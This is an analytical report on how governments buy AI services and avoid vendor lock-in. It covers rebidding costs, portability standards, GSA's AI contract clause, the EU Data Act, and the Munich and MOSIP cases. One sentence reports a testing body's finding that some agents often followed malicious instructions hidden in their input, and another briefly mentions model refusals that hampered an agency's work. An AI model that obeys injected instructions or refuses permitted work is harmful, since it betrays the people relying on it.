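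Trial runs are the best protection against the cheap but weak bidders in Carril and colleagues' study. An agency could have every bidder, including the incumbent, process past claims whose correct outcome the agency knows. Under federal guidance, the data for independent tests should resemble the real work and the vendor should have no access to them, so the agency would have to exclude cases the incumbent's own system has already handled.

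The sample also has to be large enough. If two systems score 90% and 92% on 500 cases, the gap could easily be luck, but on 5,000 cases it would probably be real. An agency can reuse the method for every new model, but it has to replace the cases from time to time, since vendors may learn what is in them. GSA runs reliability tests before it awards multi-year contracts for USAi. Smaller agencies may need to share such tests, but officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't yet exist.

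### Paying for the handover

A new vendor usually can't take over a working service overnight, so both vendors may have to run it for a while. If the incumbent charges $1 million a month and the new vendor charges $850,000, a three-month overlap costs the agency an extra $2.55 million. Recovering that money takes 17 months of savings, so a one-year contract would end too soon. Shorter contracts give an agency more chances to switch vendors but less time to recover the cost of each switch.

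The incumbent has little reason to help a rival replace it. An agency can address this by asking bidders to price the handover in the original competition, when several vendors still want the contract. The price should cover specific work, such as explaining the system's known faults, training the new vendor's staff and exporting the data. If the agency waits until the end of the contract, the incumbent can set the price without competition. Holding back part of the final payment until the new system works would give the incumbent another reason to cooperate.

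Some American cities took similar precautions with cable. *Essays in cable television*, a study of companies in the Midwest from 1984 to 1992, describes franchise agreements that let a city transfer the equipment to a new company at "fair market value". Many cities also divided their territory among several companies, so a possible replacement was already working nearby. The study still found some opportunistic pricing after deregulation. A fair-value clause also leaves room for the dispute Williamson predicted over what the equipment is worth.

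An agency buying AI needs to settle its data and intellectual property rights before it awards the first contract. Officials on the Maven programme held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff to work out which of these rights they would need for future competition. They told GAO they still wanted more training afterwards. If a well-funded military programme finds this hard, a county welfare office will probably need a standard contract that someone else has written.

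### What rebidding costs

Each round of bidding takes officials' time and costs bidders money, which the bidders try to recover in their prices. Kang and Miller found that attracting one more bid can cost a lot compared with what it saves. A World Bank note on franchising identifies another cost, that of catching companies that cheat on their contracts. An agency with a $50,000 subscription should probably just check the prices of two other products and renew if neither is cheaper.

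Changing vendors also burdens users. Staff have to learn a new system and may make more mistakes while they do. People who depend on the service may face delays, which an agency's cost estimate can easily leave out because they don't appear in its budget.

Rebidding can also discourage improvements near the end of a contract. Suppose an improvement would cost the vendor $3 million and save it $2 million a year. With three years left, the vendor gains $3 million by making it. With one year left, it loses $1 million unless it expects to win again. An agency can reduce this problem by paying for the improvement and owning the result, or by giving credit for good performance when it compares the next bids. That credit favors the incumbent, so the agency should let rivals earn the same credit for their work elsewhere.

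### When rebidding is only a formality

A competition achieves little if the incumbent knows it can't lose. This happens when the requirements describe the incumbent's product, when rivals lack the time or information to prepare a serious bid, or when the agency has no money to run the old and new services side by side during a handover. It also happens when the agency starts too late, as ministers did before the break clause in the NHS's contract with Palantir.

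The number of bids is a poor measure of competition, because companies may submit weak bids to stay on good terms with an agency. Vendor turnover isn't reliable either. In the example where both vendors' costs are 10, the incumbent keeps the contract under either rule, but it charges 14 under one and 10 under the other. An auditor would learn more by checking whether the incumbent improved its offer when rivals appeared, and by asking companies that considered bidding why they decided not to.

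## Open standards and portability

A company is more likely to bid for an AI service if it can take over the agency's records, connections and tests without rebuilding them. Open standards help because any vendor may implement them on equal terms, but they don't make a service portable by themselves. For example, a new vendor might open every file it receives and still not know that "4" in the status column means an appeal is pending.

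### What can move to a new vendor

Some layers of an AI service move much more easily than others.

| Layer | Open standards | Who governs them | What can fail to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | JSON, XML | Internet Engineering Task Force and Ecma (JSON), World Wide Web Consortium (XML) | Meaning of codes, links between records |
| Model interface | No universal one; many vendors copy OpenAI's format | OpenAI controls its own format | Special features, tuned prompts |
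| Agent tools | Model Context Protocol, Agent2Agent | Projects under the Linux Foundation | Permissions, skill in using the tools |
| Model weights | ONNX and other open file formats | Linux Foundation (ONNX) | Closed models, fine-tuned changes |
| Tests and workflows | BPMN for workflows, nothing dominant for AI tests | Object Management Group (BPMN) | Tests kept in a vendor's tool, vendor-specific steps |

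Data is the easiest layer to move. Almost any software can read JSON and XML, which are text formats that label each value. Many AI systems also store embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning and let the system search by topic. One model can't use another's embeddings, but a new vendor can recompute them from the original text. For a million documents of 2,000 tokens each, at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $200. The agency therefore needs to keep its documents and its staff's corrections when it changes vendors, but it can replace the embeddings.

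The model interface is the format in which software sends a request to a model and receives the answer. OpenAI's format spread because other developers copied it, so an agency can often point its software at a rival's model with few changes. Anthropic offers such an interface for Claude, but has recommended it in its documentation for comparing models and not for permanent use, because some settings don't work. OpenAI can also decide alone to withdraw an interface. In August 2025 it announced that it would shut down its Assistants interface a year later, so customers who had built on it would have to rewrite their software even if they stayed with OpenAI. Prompts also need retesting after a change of model, although most lose little accuracy.

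The main standard for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. Each outside system, such as a case database, gets a small program that lists the actions the system offers. The agent reads the list, requests an action and receives the result. Connecting four models to 25 systems could take 100 connectors without a common protocol. A shared protocol reduces that to 25, provided all four models support it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted MCP in 2025, and in December of that year Anthropic gave it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Google had already given the Linux Foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different vendors pass tasks to each other.

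MCP standardises how a model connects to tools and data, but changing vendors still takes a lot of work. A benefits agency may let an agent read a claimant's file but require an official to approve any change, and it may have built that rule into the incumbent's software. A new model may also pick the wrong tool more often than the old one did. The agency saves nothing by using MCP if the incumbent owns the connectors.

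Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. If a developer publishes them, many companies can run the model, but an agency that rents a closed model has no weights to take to another vendor. Fine-tuning adjusts a model using the agency's own examples, and the changes work only on that model. To get the same effect on another model, the agency has to repeat the fine-tuning, so it should keep the examples.

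Workflows have an old and widely used standard, BPMN, which describes the steps of a process as a diagram that software can read. AI tests have no comparable standard. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to close its Evals testing service on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that used OpenAI's service to check Claude would have had to replace its model and its testing tool at the same time. An agency can avoid this by keeping its test cases and correct answers in ordinary files.

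### Contract terms and the White House memo

Standards are of little use if the contract lets the vendor refuse to hand anything over. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It tells federal agencies to settle who owns the data and the results, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. It also tells them to use portable data and models, clear licences, transparent prices and knowledge transfer to guard against lock-in.

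The memo has large gaps. It excludes AI features inside common commercial products such as word processors. It also excludes national security systems, though military buyers account for most of the potential value of federal AI contracts. Its contract requirements began applying to invitations to bid in the autumn of 2025. GSA made its $1 deals after OMB issued the memo but before agencies had to follow it. Because the memo instructs agencies rather than vendors, a vendor has to provide an export only if its contract requires one.

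An agency may own its data but be unable to use it. A contract that makes exit practical also sets the export format, requires an explanation of every field, and permits another company to work with the files. The agency can then rehearse the exit, for example by exporting 1,000 cases each year and paying another company to load them. If 30 arrive without their attachments, the agency finds out while the incumbent still hopes for a renewal and has a reason to fix the fault.

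### GSA's AI clause

GSA turned the memo into standard contract language, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. The agency published a draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the clause at the end of September. It made the clause mandatory for new contracts from 19 October, before starting formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to older contracts, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

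| Subject | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including office tools |
| Foreign technology | Banned, down to the components | Preference for US-controlled models, with incidental foreign parts allowed | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down for fully open models or open-source components |
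| Political content | Vendors must keep "ideological dogmas" out | Vendors must not embed partisan judgements | Vendors must make reasonable efforts at accuracy, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap, with the percentage left blank | Up to 25% of the order |

GSA's March text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would give the government ownership of everything its employees put into a system, everything the system produced and any custom work, including changes made by fine-tuning. The vendor would keep its underlying model. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft added protection for material the vendor already owned, and vendors would not have to disclose source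 code, model weights or trade secrets. An agency could therefore own the changes to a model but be unable to run them, because they work only with weights that the vendor keeps.

When a contract ends, the issued clause also requires the vendor to permanently delete the government's data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights, embeddings and backups, unless officials direct otherwise in writing. This protects privacy, but an agency that hasn't checked its export by then could lose the only working copy.

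The March draft gave the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", the position the Pentagon had just taken in its dispute with Anthropic. In June, GSA narrowed the licence to the work described in the contract. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the June draft kept a ban on refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Neither draft required a vendor to retrain its model, so refusals caused by training, like those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered in 2025, could have continued.

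The March draft required vendors to let agencies export chats, documents and knowledge bases in open formats, with enough explanation for another system to rebuild the links between records. It also required them to avoid proprietary technology that would "create vendor dependencies". Read literally, that second requirement would rule out almost every commercial model, since each one behaves differently and only its developer can supply it. But the draft also let an agency and a vendor revise the portability terms in any individual order, so a hurried official could have traded them for a discount. The June draft kept the duty to export in open formats, and Will's account of GSA's later changes doesn't mention any change to that duty.

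The issued clause requires a vendor retiring a model to make reasonable efforts to offer its successor alongside it for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version, so that agencies have time to test the replacement. As Zava points out, "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to arrange early access. Agencies may also run their own automated tests on the system as their staff use it. These rights help only agencies with people who can write the tests and understand the results.

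Under the 25% limit on shutdown costs, a vendor with a $4 million order would owe at most $1 million, and only if the government terminates the contract because the vendor broke it. The term does not help an agency that leaves for a better product when its contract expires.

### Open models and the objections to the clause

The strongest objections to the March draft concerned its ban on foreign components. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, called the ban "overly broad" and pointed out that American firms also rely on open-source components developed by international communities. In June, GSA replaced the ban with a preference for US-controlled models.

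That draft still required contractors to pass obligations down to the model's developer. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download may have no contract with the government and never see its data. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's argument that such developers couldn't comply, so the rule would exclude their models. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but, like Nvidia, thought the obligations unworkable for open-weight developers.

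In July, Nvidia and more than 230 other companies argued in a letter that open-weight models help users avoid dependence on one provider. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since anyone who runs an open model needs chips, but the argument is sound. OpenAI and Google, which earn far more from closed models, also signed the letter.

GSA addressed much of this criticism. The issued clause passes obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data. Its exemption from the foreign-control rules covers fewer open models than it first appears to. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 summary by Wiley, explains that a model is "fully open" only if its design, weights, code and training data are published. Most well-known open models, including Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, come with published weights but not training data, so they count as "open-weight" and get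 no exemption.

The reason for the distinction is that nobody can read a model's billions of parameters and tell what its developer taught it. Published training data makes inspection easier, though still difficult. But the rule treats a downloaded copy on a government computer much like a service that a foreign company operates, even though the company can't switch off the copy or read what officials type into it.

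Civil society groups worried more about political control than about lock-in. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause much less harmful than the drafts but said an administration could still use the accuracy rule to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. The clause also gives the government the right to suspend a model at any time. This is a useful defence against a vendor that changes its product, but officials could also use it to punish a vendor for answers they dislike.

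### Switching rules in the European Union

The EU's Data Act gives customers exit rights by law, so a public body has them even if its officials did not ask for them. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025 to cloud providers and other companies that offer computing or software over the internet, which should cover most rented AI services. A customer can leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may extend this period once and has at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve its data.

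Providers may now charge only what a switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. These charges are often a small part of the cost of switching. At an assumed 9 cents per gigabyte, moving 100 terabytes out of a cloud costs $9,000, far less than rebuilding the connections to an agency's other systems. The customer still has to pay for that rebuilding, and a provider may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

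The duties also differ by type of service. A company that rents out basic computing power must take reasonable steps to help the customer get similar results from a new provider. A company that sells software must offer open interfaces and export data in a common format, but it need not make a rival's product work like its own or reveal its trade secrets. A government that switches to a new AI claims system can therefore take its records with it, but not the old system's model.

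Services built mostly to one customer's requirements are exempt from several of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exemption to most of the switching rules for many customised services under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. Vendors had argued that reopening old contracts would be expensive. But customised systems are the hardest for an agency to leave, so the proposal would weaken the law where public buyers most need it.

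### USAi and shared platforms

A government can also put its own platform between its staff and the vendors, as GSA did with USAi in August 2025. Employees sign in to one site to chat, summarise documents or write code, and they choose which model answers. Agencies' own software can also send requests through the platform, and managers can see how their staff use it. An agency can switch models without signing a new contract or making its employees learn a new interface.

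This removes many of the switching costs of a general assistant, but far fewer of those of a system that decides claims.

USAi was free for its first year. According to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026), GSA began charging a platform fee in September 2026, plus "passthrough usage costs", meaning what the vendors charge for the models. GSA gave no amounts. If an agency used $147,000 of tokens a year, an invented fee of $50,000 would add about a third to its bill. That could still be cheaper than paying to secure and test several assistants separately.

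USAi's free year followed by a fee is what critics feared from OpenAI and Anthropic. GSA has no shareholders to reward, and an agency can complain to the White House or Congress if the fee is unreasonable. But an agency whose staff keep their chats and prompts on USAi will still find leaving inconvenient, and the agency also depends on GSA's choice of models. When GSA removed Claude after President Trump's order, every agency on the platform lost it at once. A shared platform makes each vendor easier to replace but gives whoever runs the platform more control, so agencies need the same export rights from GSA as from a company.

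### Models a government can run itself

An open-weight model offers more independence than any contract term, because the government can keep a copy. The vendor can't retire that copy, raise its price or withdraw it on another government's orders, as Anthropic had to do with two of its models in June 2026. The government's rights to use the model depend on the licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 under a standard open-source licence that permits almost any use, whereas Meta's licence for Llama 4 excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

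Open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. Using a combined index of benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. They still trail by some months, and most of the strongest are Chinese. This lag hardly matters for summarising letters, but it matters more for agents that do long tasks or look for security flaws, where the newest models can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

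American agencies can't easily use the strongest of these models, because a contractor that offers one is still subject to GSA's foreign-control terms. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. An agency that hosts a model itself would have to find and fix such weaknesses without the developer's help.

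Hosting a model is expensive for a small user because the machines cost the same whether or not anyone is using them. Suppose an agency rents a server with eight AI chips at $3 per chip per hour. It pays about $210,000 a year, or $420,000 with a second server in case the first one fails. An engineer at $250,000 a year brings the total to $670,000. The agency with 1,000 employees that would pay $147,000 a year for discounted tokens would pay more than four times as much to host its own model. Even if its heavy users switched to agents and the token bill rose to $627,000, hosting would still cost slightly more.

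An agency with ten times as many users and a bill of $6.27 million might save a lot, depending on how many more servers it needed. Smaller agencies could share one installation, or rent an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. Several companies can host the same model, so an agency can change hosts and keep its prompts and fine-tuning. This gives it much of the bargaining power it would have if it ran the model on its own servers.

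An agency may also benefit from an open-weight model that it never uses for daily work. If it has tested the model and knows what hosting would cost, the incumbent can't charge much more than that without risking the contract.

### France's preference for open software

Governments have tried to reduce their dependence on software companies before, with mixed results. In September 2012 the French prime minister told ministries to consider open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify, whenever they bought or replaced a system. Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School studied the effects in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (2019) by comparing France with other European countries before and after the policy.

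Nagle found that people in France made nearly 600,000 more open-source contributions each year than they would have otherwise. He estimated that paying programmers for the same work would have cost up to about $20 million a year. The number of French IT start-ups grew by an extra 9% to 18% a year, and employment in IT-related jobs by 6.6% to 14%. Software patents fell by 5% to 16%, which could mean less invention or less interest in patenting it.

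These are large effects for a policy that only stated a preference. The comparison could also reflect other changes in France at the time, including separate support for start-ups. Nagle measured the French technology industry, not what ministries paid or how easily they changed vendors. But a bigger local industry gives a government more companies to choose from, and rebidding seems unlikely to work without them.

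### Munich's move to Linux and back

Munich tried to leave Microsoft completely. In 2003 the city council decided to replace Windows on its office computers with Linux, a free operating system. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, interrupted a holiday to see the mayor, and the company cut its offer from $36.6 million to $23.7 million, but the council still chose Linux. The 35% cut shows that a believable threat to leave can get a city a much lower price, even if it decides to stay.

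The city had moved about 15,000 computers to Linux by the end of 2013, later than planned. It put the cost at about €23 million and estimated that comparable upgrades to Microsoft's products would have cost €34 million. A study that Microsoft commissioned from Hewlett-Packard put the Linux project at about €60 million, a figure the city rejected. The two sides disagreed about which costs to include, so neither total establishes whether the move saved money.

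In 2017, under a mayor who had long criticised the project, the council voted to return to Windows. It planned to spend about €50 million on the new Windows computers, as part of an IT programme of nearly €90 million.

Some of Munich's difficulties came from a lack of shared standards. Its staff used an open document format, but other governments and companies mostly sent Microsoft files, which didn't always display correctly. Some specialist programs ran only on Windows, so the city never got rid of it entirely.

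The city also had problems unrelated to Linux. Its computer support was split among many departments, which slowed repairs and updates. Accenture, a Microsoft partner, reviewed the system in 2016 and named this arrangement as a main cause of the trouble. A return to Windows wouldn't fix that. Politics also mattered, since one mayor strongly supported the project and the next did not. Microsoft moved its German headquarters into the city in 2016, and critics linked the move to the vote, but nobody has shown that it influenced the result.

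### Schleswig-Holstein's current migration

In 2024, the government of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided to replace Microsoft Office with the free LibreOffice on about 30,000 computers, and to replace Windows later. In October 2025, it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to open-source software. By that December, it had switched nearly 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration to LibreOffice.

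The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year on completing the move. At that rate, the savings would cover the year's spending in a little over seven months. But these figures come from the ministry in charge of the project and leave out earlier spending and lost staff time. Employees, including some in the courts, complained about delays and faults during the email move.

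Most of the remaining 20% depended on specialist programs that work only with Word or Excel. An agency that adds an AI assistant to such a program could likewise find the assistant easy to replace but still be stuck with the program.

The state learned from Munich and changed its office software before the operating system. A single IT provider, which the state co-owns, serves its offices. The state also began later than Munich, when much more software ran in a web browser and the operating system mattered less. Its coalition has supported the plan so far, but the project has not yet been tested under a government that opposes it.

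### Open identity systems

National identity systems are closer to AI services because they use pattern-recognition software to check whether a person's fingerprints, eyes or face are already on file. Many governments bought the whole system from one company and then found that only that company could read the stored records or connect new equipment. In 2018 a research institute in Bangalore started the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP) with money from the Gates Foundation and other donors. Governments can use its software for free, and it has published interfaces for scanners and matching software so that they can buy those parts from different companies.

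The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have adopted MOSIP. The Philippines had registered more than 80 million people by the end of 2023. It still bought its matching software from the French company Idemia, but in principle it can replace Idemia without rebuilding the rest of the system. Although MOSIP is free, the Philippines also had to pay for other things, including scanners, data centres and staff to register people across the country.

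Millions of Filipinos then waited years for their plastic cards, and in 2024 the central bank ended its contract with the supplier for failing to deliver. An open identity platform couldn't have prevented this, because the failure was in making the cards and managing the supplier.

When India built Aadhaar, the identity system that inspired MOSIP, it hired three companies to match biometric records at the same time. They worked through a common interface, and India paid them for each person processed and gave more of the work to whichever performed best. Officials could therefore compare the vendors every day on real cases and move work between them without a new competition. The system cost roughly a dollar per person, though much of that low cost was due to the size of the order. An agency could arrange an AI service in the same way if it controlled the interface and the records.

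India's experience also shows that portability is an incomplete measure of success, because a government can be free to replace every vendor and still run a service that harms people. Some poor families lost food rations when the system couldn't match their fingerprints or when nobody had linked their ration cards to it.

### When large vendors write the standards

Large vendors can afford to send engineers to every committee that writes a standard, but a county welfare office can't. Microsoft's document format is the best-known example of how a vendor can use this advantage. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved the OpenDocument format in 2006, and governments began to ask for it. Microsoft then proposed its own format as a standard, with a specification of about 6,000 pages. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing support if they joined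 the national committee and voted in favour. The Swedish standards body annulled its vote in 2007. Microsoft said the offer was against its policy.

ISO approved Microsoft's format in 2008. Governments could then require an "open standard" and go on buying Microsoft Office. Rivals could implement the format, but they struggled to reproduce everything Microsoft's programs did with it. Munich's staff had this problem with the files they received.

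Commercial interests can also delay a standard. Timothy Simcoe, in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), studied the Internet Engineering Task Force between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. He measured each committee's mix of "suits" from companies and "beards" from universities and nonprofits. Committees with more suits took longer to agree, as one would expect when members have money at stake in the details.

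Anthropic wrote MCP before asking anyone to agree to it, which avoided the delay of negotiating a standard first. Its rivals adopted the protocol quickly, which they would have been unlikely to do if it had clearly favoured Claude. The companies with the most at stake, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, now fund its foundation. Because they compete with one another, none of them can easily change the protocol to favour its own model. But they share an interest in leaving some things out. All of them would benefit if agents could connect to any database, but few would gain from a standard that let customers quickly move their chat history, permissions and saved instructions to a competitor.

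Governments can push for the missing parts by refusing to buy without them, especially if several do so together. They can also judge a standard by whether it works in practice. The Internet Engineering Task Force gives its highest status only to specifications with at least two independent, interoperable implementations. An agency could run a similar test before signing a contract by asking the likely winner to export a few hundred real cases and a competitor to load and process them.
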